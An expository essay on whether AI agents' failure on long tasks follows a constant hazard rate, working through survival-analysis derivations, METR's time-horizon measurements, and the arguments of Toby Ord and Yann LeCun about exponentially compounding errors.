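# Constant hazard rates and task failure: when a chain of independent subtasks gives exponential survival

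## The argument and the measurements behind it

AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps, such as running code, reading files and looking things up. They fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. One explanation is a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent has the same small chance of failing in each equal stretch of a task. If a single failure makes the whole attempt fail, the chance of success falls exponentially as the task gets longer. Toby Ord proposed this explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using mathematics from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail.

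Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, was trying to explain why an agent may manage a task that takes a person 8 hours but not one that takes 16. This is puzzling because a 16-hour task looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row, and an agent that has done the first half ought to be able to do the second.

Ord answers that the second half need not be harder than the first. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it completes a two-day job only 25% of the time, which is too rarely to be useful. The chance of success also falls for better agents, but more slowly. An agent that succeeds on 90% of days has a 59% chance of getting through a five-day week without failing.

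### Survival curves, hazard rates and half-lives

A survival curve, S(t), gives the probability of reaching length t without failing. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small unit of length, given no failure so far. If 90 of 100 attempts have already failed and one of the remaining 10 fails in the next minute, the hazard rate is 10% a minute, even though only 1% of the original attempts failed in that minute.

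In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant λ and the survival curve is S(t) = exp(-λt). In radioactive decay, for example, an atom has the same chance of decaying in the next second however long it has already lasted. The surviving fraction of a sample therefore halves over a fixed interval, the half-life, which equals ln 2 / λ, or roughly 0.69/λ. Ord points out that the half-life is also the median *remaining* lifespan from any starting point, and that only the exponential curve has this property.

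For agents, t is usually human time, meaning how long a skilled person needs for the task, rather than how long the agent takes. An agent with a half-life of one hour of human time would succeed on 71% of half-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

In this argument, a failure is the point after which an attempt can no longer succeed. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's handbook of statistical methods, uses the hazard rate only for things that stay failed once they fail, and a different measure for machines that someone repairs. A bug that an agent writes and then fixes ten minutes later therefore doesn't count as a failure. Nobody may notice a failure when it happens. For example, an agent can misread its instructions in the third minute and keep working for hours.

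### How METR measures agents

Ord drew his evidence from METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. Of these, 97 came from the HCAST benchmark and take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another 66 are single steps of a programmer's work, lasting 1 to 30 seconds. The remaining seven, from the RE-Bench benchmark, are machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

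The tasks vary widely in length. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and the file names make the answer obvious. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the rules. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make an existing tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

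METR paid professionals to do the tasks so it could measure how long each one takes. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no successful attempts and relied on researchers' estimates. The professionals were skilled but new to each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be, so an "eight-hour task" is one that takes such a person eight hours. People who already know the code can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

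The agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. METR scored every run as a success or a failure. Where a task naturally gives a score on a sliding scale, METR set a pass mark to represent human performance. An agent's success rate plotted against human time, across all these different tasks, is its success curve. METR summarises it with a fitted formula:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

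Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a human time t, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the formula gives one half for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon, or T50. The slope β determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an agent succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and a fifth of those four times as long. An exponential curve with the same horizon gives success rates of a quarter and a sixteenth for those tasks.

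Statisticians call this curve log-logistic because it is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. Kwa and colleagues adapted it from the statistics of human testing, where a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. They used the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. They did not derive the curve from a theory of how agents fail.

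METR's measurements differ from what Ord wanted to explain. A survival curve shows how many attempts at a task have not yet failed at each point in the task. METR's success curve is based on whether each run passed or failed, with no record of when a failed run went wrong, and it uses different tasks for different lengths. Treating it as a survival curve requires assuming that a 30-minute task carries the same risk as the first 30 minutes of a 60-minute task. This prefix assumption may be roughly true, but METR's results do not test it.

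METR's idea of a task gives some reason for caution about treating long tasks as chains of independent subtasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its current results, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. METR uses "task" to mean a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. The typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes the next problem. The 16-hour tasks in the suite are therefore not pairs of 8-hour tasks, and the Monday-and-Tuesday example is an idealisation of them. Ord's explanation can still work if longer tasks offer proportionally more chances to fail, but their length alone doesn't show that they do.

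The 50% time horizon, as measured by METR's method, rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days over that period. These estimates depend on the task suite as well as the models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

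The suite is running short of hard tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its page. The same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest task in the original suite took 30 hours, which leaves little data above 16 hours, and a curve's midpoint is hard to locate with so little data beyond it.

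The other end of the curve has a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% time horizons (T80), which were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, but they could not estimate horizons for higher success rates with any confidence. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon (T99) because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Much practical work requires about 99% reliability, so people who want that number have to extrapolate, and their estimate depends heavily on which curve they choose.

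The 80% horizon in these results doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, but this doesn't support a constant hazard rate. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought, Ord infers from the similar doubling times that agents improve by cutting their hazard rate by the same factor everywhere. He argues that dividing the hazard rate by k stretches the curve sideways by a factor of k, whatever the curve's shape, so every horizon grows by that factor.

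Ord's rule that halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon is correct when the hazard rate is constant, but not in general. According to NIST, when a curve stretches by a factor of k, the new hazard rate at t is the old hazard rate at t/k, divided by k. If the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, for example, halving it everywhere makes every horizon four times as long, rather than twice. Equal doubling times do suggest that the success curve has kept its shape on a logarithmic scale while sliding towards longer tasks. Both exponential and log-logistic curves can do that.

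### From missile parts to AI agents

The calculation is much older than AI. NIST traces the vocabulary of failure rates to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable premiums. Engineers took up the calculation when they found that machines made of many good parts often didn't work. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, credit Robert Lusser, who worked on Germany's V-1 missile in the Second World War, with the product rule for components in series. If a system works only when every component works, and the components fail independently, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. A machine with 100 such parts, each 99% reliable, works 37% of the time. Multiplying independent probabilities was already known by then, so Lusser is presumably credited with recognizing what it implied for missiles.

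Engineers also had evidence about the hazard rate itself. According to NIST, many kinds of mechanical and electronic components have a failure rate that starts high, levels off for most of the product's useful life, and climbs again as parts wear out. A constant hazard rate describes the long middle period reasonably well. When people first applied the same argument to language models, they had no comparable record of failure rates.

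The best-known version of the argument for language models comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and Meta. In March 2023 he spoke on the "yes" side of the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LeCun let e be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1-e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He also made the case in online posts, and the Japanese-language notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* quote him as saying that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem. He was still presenting the argument a year later in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), where he called the flaw "not fixable (without a major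 redesign)".

The formula on that slide came without its assumptions. Another version, quoted by the marketing trade publication PPC Land in its coverage of one of his seminars, adds "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions: the error probability is the same at every token, errors are independent of one another, and no error is recoverable. Miranda also calculates half-lives of about 70 tokens if e is 1% and about 700 if e is 0.1%. At 0.1%, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. If a model regularly gets answers of that length right, either its e is far smaller or most of its wrong tokens don't make the final answer wrong.

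Ord's version, published in May 2025, has the same mathematical form as LeCun's, but it starts from measured success rates. LeCun started from how a language model produces text, and his slide gives no measured value for e. Ord measured length in minutes of human time instead of tokens and drew exponential curves over METR's published results for six agents. He judged that these curves fitted about as well overall as METR's own, with one free parameter instead of two. From this he tentatively inferred that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. This inference is fragile because different causes can produce similar curves. Ord claimed only that a constant hazard rate was roughly right, and he asked for a proper statistical comparison.

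Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted Gus Hamilton's new analysis of METR's data and concluded that an agent's hazard rate probably falls over the course of a task. That conclusion is also open to dispute, because, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote, a mixture of easier and harder tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task.

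## From a chain of subtasks to an exponential curve

The exponential curve that Ord proposed in 2025, and came to doubt in 2026, follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right. If the steps are independent, the product rule for missile parts applies, and the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If every step also has the same chance p of going right, that product is p^n.

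This is already an exponential function of the number of steps. Since p = exp(ln p),

p^n = exp(n ln p)

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the expression shrinks as n grows. To get from steps to human time, suppose that each step would take a skilled person d minutes. A task of t minutes has t/d steps, and its chance of success is

S(t) = exp(-λt), with λ = -(ln p)/d

An agent that gets 95% of ten-minute steps right has a λ of about 0.0051 per minute. Its half-life, ln 2 / λ, is 135 minutes, or thirteen and a half steps.

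### Letting the steps shrink

The formula p^n gives the chance of success only at the ends of steps. Between those points, the chance depends on when the risk occurs within each step. Suppose each step takes an hour, p is 0.9, and all the risk falls in the last minute, when the agent submits its work. The survival curve then looks like a staircase. It stays at 1 for 59 minutes, drops to 0.9, stays there for most of the second hour, and drops to 0.81. An exponential curve fits exactly for tasks lasting a whole number of hours, but it gives a 5% chance of failure on a half-hour task, which the agent never fails.

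The survival curve becomes smooth as the steps get shorter while the risk per minute stays the same. Suppose the risk is 1% per minute and the task takes one hour. If the hour consists of six ten-minute steps, each with a 10% chance of failure, the agent succeeds 53.1% of the time. With sixty one-minute steps at 1% each, it succeeds 54.7% of the time. With 3,600 one-second steps, it succeeds 54.88% of the time, which equals the limit, exp(-0.6), to two decimal places.

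Random's *The Exponential Distribution*, a chapter of an online probability text, contains the general proof. If each unit of length holds n steps and each step fails with probability λ/n, the chance of surviving to length t is (1 - λ/n)^(nt), which approaches exp(-λt) as n grows. The risk per step has to shrink in proportion to the step's length. If it stayed at 1% while the steps got shorter, the chance of finishing an hour-long task would fall toward zero. An error rate therefore needs a unit, because an agent that fails 1% of the time per token is far worse than one that fails 1% of the time per hour of work.

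The same curve follows directly from the hazard rate. At any point t, the hazard rate h(t) is the speed at which the survival curve is falling, divided by its height at that point. Integrating this relationship gives a formula that holds for every smooth survival curve:

S(t) = exp(-∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The integral adds up the hazard between the start and t. When the hazard rate is a constant λ, the total is λt and the survival curve is exponential. Any other pattern of risk gives a different total at some length, and so a different curve, which means that survival is exponential only if the hazard rate is constant.

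If an agent can fail from several independent causes, each with a constant hazard rate, its total hazard rate is their sum, which is also constant. For example, an agent that misreads its instructions at a rate of 0.5% per minute and breaks its working environment at 0.2% per minute has a total hazard rate of 0.7% per minute and a half-life of 99 minutes.

### Memorylessness and the squaring rule

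Suppose an agent has worked for s minutes without failing. Its chance of getting through another t minutes is the chance of surviving to s + t divided by the chance of surviving to s:

S(s + t) / S(s) = exp(-λ(s + t)) / exp(-λs) = exp(-λt)

The chance of surviving any further length of time does not depend on s, the time already spent. Statisticians call this property memorylessness. If the half-life is one hour, one run in 32 survives the first five hours. Each run that does has a 50% chance of surviving the sixth, the same chance a new run has of surviving its first.

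Ord rightly thought that a constant hazard rate would be surprising in a reasoning agent. After five hours, an agent has learned a good deal about the code it is working on. It has also filled its working memory with old output and made decisions that may turn out badly. For its hazard rate to stay constant, these changes must either have no effect on the risk of failure or have effects that happen to cancel out.

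When s and t are equal, the same equation gives S(2t) = S(t)², so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 81% of two-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Likewise, the chance of success on a task half as long is the square root of the original chance, so an agent that completes 36% of day-long jobs should complete 60% of half-day jobs.

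### Dividing a task more finely

Few real programming tasks fall into pieces of equal length and difficulty. Ord anticipated this objection and gave a second formulation that doesn't mention any particular steps. In this version, the chance of completing a piece of work depends only on its total length. An agent would have the same chance of completing an hour's work whether someone treated it as a single task, split it into four quarter-hours, or cut it into one half-hour piece and thirty pieces of a minute each.

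For a task cut into two parts of lengths s and t, the condition is

S(s + t) = S(s) S(t)

This is the memorylessness equation with S(s) moved to the other side. Exponential curves are the only survival curves that satisfy it and fall gradually towards zero. The proof in Random uses little more than school algebra. Let a be S(1), the chance of surviving one hour, and suppose a lies between 0 and 1.

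Write a for S(1), the probability of surviving one hour. Two hours are one hour plus another, so S(2) = a², and likewise S(n) = a^n for any whole number n. An hour is also n pieces of 1/n hours each, so S(1/n)^n = a and therefore S(1/n) = a^(1/n). Putting m of these pieces together gives S(m/n) = a^(m/n), which covers every fraction. Any other length, such as √2 hours, has fractions arbitrarily close to it on both sides. Because a survival curve never rises, S(√2) must lie between the values of S at the fractions below √2 and those above it, and a^√2 is the only number that does so for all of them. So S(t) = a^t for every length t, which is the same as S(t) = exp(-λt) with λ = -ln a.

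The condition that the curve never rises, or some similarly mild condition, is needed to rule out other solutions to the equation. Those solutions jump about so wildly that none could be a survival curve.

Ord's second formulation, that success doesn't depend on how finely one divides a task, is therefore equivalent to his conclusion and gives the constant hazard rate no separate support. Anyone who doubts the exponential curve has the same reason to doubt the formulation.

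It also doesn't remove the assumption of equal difficulty. If the equation holds for every way of cutting up a task, then any two pieces of equal length carry the same risk, wherever they come in the task, which is more than the original chain of steps required. In the staircase example, whole-hour steps combine exactly as p^n, but the condition fails when an hour is divided in half.

The formulation makes it easier to see what would count against a constant hazard rate. Suppose an agent makes most of its fatal mistakes in the first ten minutes, while it is working out what the task is. It is then much more likely to complete one 60-minute task than to complete all of six separate 10-minute tasks, because it goes through that risky period once instead of six times.

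### Horizons at other success rates

If the hazard rate is constant, one measured horizon is enough to calculate all the others. Let T_a be the length at which an agent succeeds with probability a. Then exp(-λT_a) = a, which gives T_a = -ln(a)/λ. Dividing one horizon by another removes λ:

T_a / T_b = ln(a) / ln(b)

The ratio is the same for weak and strong agents. The table below gives four horizons as fractions of the 50% horizon, along with their lengths for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The last column shows how long each horizon would take to reach the current 50% horizon if all horizons doubled every seven months, the rate Ord used.

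| Horizon | Fraction of T50 | Length if T50 is 10 hours | Delay behind T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T80 | 0.322 | 3 hours 13 minutes | 11 months |
| T90 | 0.152 | 91 minutes | 19 months |
| T99 | 0.0145 | 8.7 minutes | 43 months |
| T99.9 | 0.00144 | 52 seconds | 66 months |

At high success rates, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, because ln(1 - ε) is very close to -ε when ε is small. Cutting the permitted failure rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore cuts the permitted task length by the same factor. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes about 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 14 months if it doubles every 131 days, METR's more recent estimate.

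These figures depend on the shape of the curve far from its midpoint. With a constant hazard rate, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. METR's log-logistic formula with a slope of 1 would put the 99% horizon at six minutes instead. Even at 80%, where data are more plentiful, the measured horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, not the third that a constant hazard rate predicts, though Ord put the gap within the margin of error. Since changing his mind, Ord has expected agents to do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than a constant hazard rate predicts.

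### From step accuracy to task length

The same calculation works in steps instead of minutes. To find how many steps an agent can complete with probability s, set p^n equal to s and solve for n:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents this as Proposition 1. It defines the horizon as the first step at which the share of runs without a mistake drops below s, so the answer rounds up to a whole number. The 50% horizon is 69 steps at a step accuracy of 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%.

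If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, half of all runs have failed by step 69, though the first mistake comes at step 100 on average. The average is higher because a minority of very long runs pulls it up.

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly ln 2 / (1 - p), or 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, however small the error rate already is. Sinha and colleagues also differentiate the formula to show that, near perfect accuracy, a small gain in accuracy lengthens the horizon by about ln 2 / (1 - p)² times the gain. An extra tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step at 90% accuracy but about seven steps at 99%.

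They use this result to argue that tests made up of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress. An improvement in step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on such a test, yet it doubles the 50% horizon. The horizon can keep doubling even as the gains in step accuracy shrink. For it to double from one step to two, four, eight and then sixteen, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so the gain required falls from 21 percentage points for the first doubling to four for the last.

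This follows from the formula and doesn't show that the horizons METR measured grew in this way. The formula is also hard to use for prediction, because a small change in step accuracy changes the horizon a lot. An evaluator who knows only that an agent's step accuracy is between 99.8% and 99.9% can only place its horizon between 347 and 693 steps. The formula also implies that an agent needs a step accuracy of 99.99% to complete 100 steps with 99% reliability.

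Sinha and colleagues offer the proposition as an illustration. It rests on much the same assumptions as LeCun's argument, and they found in their own experiments that accuracy changes during a run.

### The premises

Those assumptions imply p^n for a single chain of steps. METR's success curves cover many different tasks and measure their length in minutes, so an exponential curve requires further assumptions about human time and how tasks differ. The full argument has six premises.

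1. Every step is necessary. If an agent botches a step that the final result doesn't depend on, it can still succeed. Only steps that the result depends on count towards n.

2. An error is final. Once a step has gone wrong, nothing the agent does later can rescue the attempt. If agents can repair their mistakes, p^n gives the chance of a run without any mistakes, and the chance of success is higher.

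3. The steps are independent. This is more than p^n strictly requires. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that every step goes right always equals the product of the conditional step accuracies, meaning the chance that each step goes right given that all the earlier ones did. If each of these is p, the product is p^n even when the steps are linked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, rely on this to put a lower limit on the reliability of a procedure that checks each intermediate result before continuing. Independence matters when someone measures the steps separately and multiplies the results, because an agent's accuracy on an isolated step may differ from its accuracy on the same step after a run of successes.

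4. Step accuracy does not change during the run. Step 200 has to be as safe as step 2 for an agent that has made no mistakes so far. If accuracy falls as the run goes on, the hazard rate rises, and the chance of success drops faster than an exponential curve that starts at the same rate.

5. The number of steps is proportional to human time. Otherwise the curve may be exponential in steps but not in minutes. If the number of steps grew with the square of human time, for example, doubling a task's length would raise the chance of success to the fourth power instead of squaring it. The number of steps also depends on how someone chooses to divide the task. Liu and colleagues note that a model may answer from memory without following that division at all, in which case a long task for a person could be a very short one for the model.

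6. All tasks carry the same risk per minute. A single λ has to describe every task in the suite because METR's data, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, never show the same task at two lengths. With one constant λ for all tasks, the prefix assumption holds automatically, since any 30 minutes of work carry the same risk as any other. With a mixture of rates, the success curve stops being exponential, as Ord noted in 2025. If half the tasks at every length have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of two hours, an agent succeeds on 48% of one-hour tasks and 28% of two-hour tasks, where the squaring rule predicts 23%.

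## Unequal subtasks and length measured in human time

The premise that every step carries the same risk is the easiest one to give up. If the steps are independent but have different accuracies, p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the product rule still gives the chance of completing them all. Writing ηᵢ for -ln pᵢ turns the product into a sum:

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = exp(-(η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ))

Each step adds its own hazard, η, and the chance of success depends only on the total. A step that succeeds 99% of the time adds 0.01, and one that succeeds 80% of the time adds 0.22. An agent whose five steps have accuracies of 99%, 97%, 80%, 95% and 99% completes the task 72% of the time, regardless of their order. The 80% step contributes more than two-thirds of the total hazard.

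When subtasks differ in accuracy, using their average overestimates the chance of completing the whole task. Nine subtasks at 99% and one at 59% have an average accuracy of 95%. A chain of ten subtasks at 95% would succeed 60% of the time, but this chain succeeds 54% of the time.

Like every survival curve, the success curve is exponential in accumulated hazard, so it is exponential in human time only if hazard accumulates in proportion to human minutes.

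Small irregularities in difficulty don't matter much. If ten-minute steps alternate between 99% and 81% accuracy, the survival curve drops unevenly, but it falls by about 20% every 20 minutes and stays close to an exponential over a working day. Random variation doesn't matter either if each step's difficulty is independent of the others. If every step has an even chance of being 99% or 81% accurate, the average success rate over many tasks of n steps is exactly 0.9^n, because the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages.

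The shape of the survival curve changes when the risk depends on a step's position in the task, or when the number of steps isn't proportional to the time a human would take. Three cases with invented numbers illustrate this. They are derivations, so they aren't evidence that any real agent behaves this way.

### A risky opening decision

Suppose an agent has to decide at the outset what the task is asking for, and gets this fatally wrong 30% of the time. After that it has a constant hazard rate λ. Its survival curve is

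S(t) = 0.7 exp(-λt)

Agents do make mistakes of this kind. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4o had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. It instead searched for the tallest building completed in 1972, so its answer would have been wrong even if all its later code had been correct.

If the half-life after the opening decision is two hours, the agent succeeds on 59% of half-hour tasks and 18% of four-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape, κ, of 0.57, which looks like a steadily falling hazard rate. The two curves are close over much of the range:

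| Human time | Risky opening, then constant hazard | Weibull curve, κ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 68% | 83% |
| 30 minutes | 59% | 59% |
| 1 hour | 49% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 31% |
| 4 hours | 18% | 18% |
| 8 hours | 4% | 7% |

The Weibull curve correctly shows that the risk of failure per minute is highest early on, but it wrongly shows that risk continuing to fall after the opening. An agent five hours into its work is no safer than one ten minutes in, although the fitted curve implies that it is much safer. This agent also has no 80% horizon, because even the shortest task begins with a 30% chance of failure, yet the fitted curve gives one of about seven minutes.

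A fixed opening risk of that size doesn't match METR's data. The GPT-4 models and their successors in the original study got 97% to 100% of the single-step tasks right, so any opening risk they faced on longer tasks was mostly absent from the shortest ones. A realistic version of this case would need an opening risk that grows with task length.

### A random number of steps

Two tasks that take a person an hour may contain different numbers of steps. Suppose the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for events that turn up independently at a steady average rate, with c steps per minute. A task of t minutes then has ct steps on average. To find the success rate, multiply the probability of each possible number of steps by p^n and add up:

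S(t) = Σ e^(-ct) (ct)^n / n! × p^n = exp(-ct(1-p))

Survival is still exponential, with a hazard rate of c(1-p), which is the rate at which steps occur multiplied by the chance of getting one wrong.

Randomness in the number of steps helps the agent slightly. With 90% accuracy per step, the half-life is 69 minutes if there is one step every ten minutes on average, and 66 minutes if there is one exactly every ten minutes. This is because tasks that happen to have few steps raise the average success rate by more than tasks with many steps lower it.

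The result depends on steps occurring independently, so that the number of steps in the first hour doesn't help predict the number in the second. If some tasks have many steps per hour throughout and others have few, the survival curve is no longer exponential, as is the case whenever tasks of equal length differ in risk.

### Steps that don't keep pace with time

Now suppose that the number of steps grows as a power of human time, so that a task of t minutes has ct^a steps. All the steps are independent and have the same accuracy p. Then

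S(t) = p^(ct^a) = exp(-c(-ln p) t^a)

which is a Weibull curve with κ = a. With a = 0.6, a task that takes ten times as long has only about four times as many steps. If a one-hour task has ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, the agent succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks. A ten-hour task has about 40 steps, and the agent succeeds on 13% of those. If the number of steps had grown in proportion to time, there would be 100 of them and the success rate would be 0.6%.

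This matters for Ord's change of mind in 2026, which was based on fitted values of κ around 0.6. A chain of identical, independent steps, with no improvement in the agent along the way, would produce the same value if the number of steps grew less than proportionally with the task's length in human minutes. A κ of 0.6 would therefore count against a constant hazard rate per human minute, but it wouldn't by itself rule out such a chain.

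### Are human minutes a good count of steps?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps, and it chose human time as its measure for this reason. At first sight, the results of Kwa and colleagues fit this view. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rounded to 100% on the single-step tasks but was only 23% on the longer HCAST tasks.

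We can't tell from those scores whether each minute of human time contains about the same number of steps. A step accuracy that rounds to 100% could be 99.5%, which would give a 50% horizon of 138 steps, or high enough to give a horizon of many thousands. The two kinds of task also differ in what their times include. For the single-step tasks, METR started the clock after people had read the general instructions, so those times leave out most of the work of getting oriented.

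Some work is quick for people but hard for agents. Ord gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples, and rote mathematics as an example of the reverse. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which compares results from nine existing benchmarks and Tesla's driving software, estimates that 50% horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. In a sample of 550 failures on one computer-use benchmark, its creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters. A click takes a person about a second, with almost no risk of error, so it adds very little to a task's length measured in human time.

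Differences this large also occur within software. Kwa and colleagues tried agents on the issues from METR's own code that staff and contractors had worked on. Two of these issues were about equally long by either group's times. Staff needed about five minutes for each, and contractors needed 81 and 93 minutes. On the 81-minute issue, which was a missing folder in a data pipeline, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1. The 93-minute issue required simple comments across ten files, and no model completed it in 30 attempts.

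METR accepts that its human times are probably too long, because the people it timed were new to the work. If every time were twice what it should be, the estimated λ would be half what it should be, but the curve would keep its shape. The argument would therefore still hold, since the shape changes only if the proportional error varies with task length.

There are reasons to think that the hazard per minute of measured human time rises with task length. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Suppose reading takes a fixed five minutes and carries no risk for an agent. A ten-minute task then has five minutes of risky work and a 20-minute task has fifteen, so doubling the length triples the total hazard.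 METR also timed only the people who succeeded, often fewer than half of those who tried the longest tasks, and the researchers suspect that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are.

Both errors narrow the range of recorded times, so the number of steps grows faster than recorded minutes, which pushes the fitted κ up. They therefore can't explain why κ comes out below 1, and correcting them would tend to lower it further.

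### Length and difficulty together

Despite these exceptions, human time predicts the results on METR's tasks fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation in average success rates (an R² of about 0.8). They also warn that tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard they are for models.

Longer tasks may have harder steps as well as more of them, so a strong correlation between length and difficulty doesn't show that the number of steps is the cause. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", counting features such as unclear feedback, limited resources and mistakes that an agent can't undo. Longer tasks tended to be messier, and very few short tasks scored highly. On the HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would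 predict. METR chose these features partly because it expected them to trouble current models, so the size of the effect may be different for later ones.

On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of mostly programming-contest problems, METR estimated that easy problems take a person 8 minutes and hard ones 40. Success fell much more steeply with length than on METR's own tasks. For the slopes to match, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, instead of five times. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder for reasons other than length.

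If the number of steps in a task of length t grows as t^a and the hazard of each step grows as t^b, the total hazard grows as t^(a+b), and the success curve is a Weibull curve with κ = a + b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the curve is exactly exponential, even though the number of steps grows more slowly than task length and each step is riskier in longer tasks. So a good exponential fit wouldn't confirm that tasks consist of equally risky steps spread evenly over time, for the same reason that a κ of 0.6 wouldn't rule out a chain.

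A task's length sometimes has little effect on success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If a half-hour video involved fifteen times as many steps as a two-minute one, the success rate would have fallen from 82% to about 5%. METR's explanation is that the number of basic steps depends on the question, and questions about long videos are about as long as questions about short ones. Video length differs from the time a person would need, since a person can skip to the relevant part, but the example shows that a success curve can fall slowly when its horizontal axis measures something other than the amount of work.

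Something similar may be happening in METR's own suite. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR uses the logarithm of human time as its measure of difficulty, but they used the results to estimate how difficulty rises with that logarithm. Difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

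That flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant number of equally risky steps per minute. An agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 21% of half-hour tasks if those have fifteen times as many steps. One possible reason is that reading time varies between tasks, so the time recorded for a short task partly reflects the length of its instructions. The times are also imperfect. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable timing for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. Whatever the cause, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement on these tasks than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

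### Every point is a different task

Even if task length were measured by a perfect count of steps, METR's success curve wouldn't be a survival curve, because each length would still be represented by different tasks. Treating it as one requires the prefix assumption, that a 30-minute task carries the same risk as the first 30 minutes of a longer task.

This assumption is clearly false for very short tasks. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds and is a complete decision that can be right or wrong. The first three seconds of the eight-hour task to speed up a trading tool are only enough to read part of the first sentence of the instructions. The assumption is more plausible for longer tasks, but still doubtful. A 30-minute task includes understanding the problem, solving it and submitting an answer, while the first half-hour of an eight-hour task may be spent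 entirely on understanding the problem.

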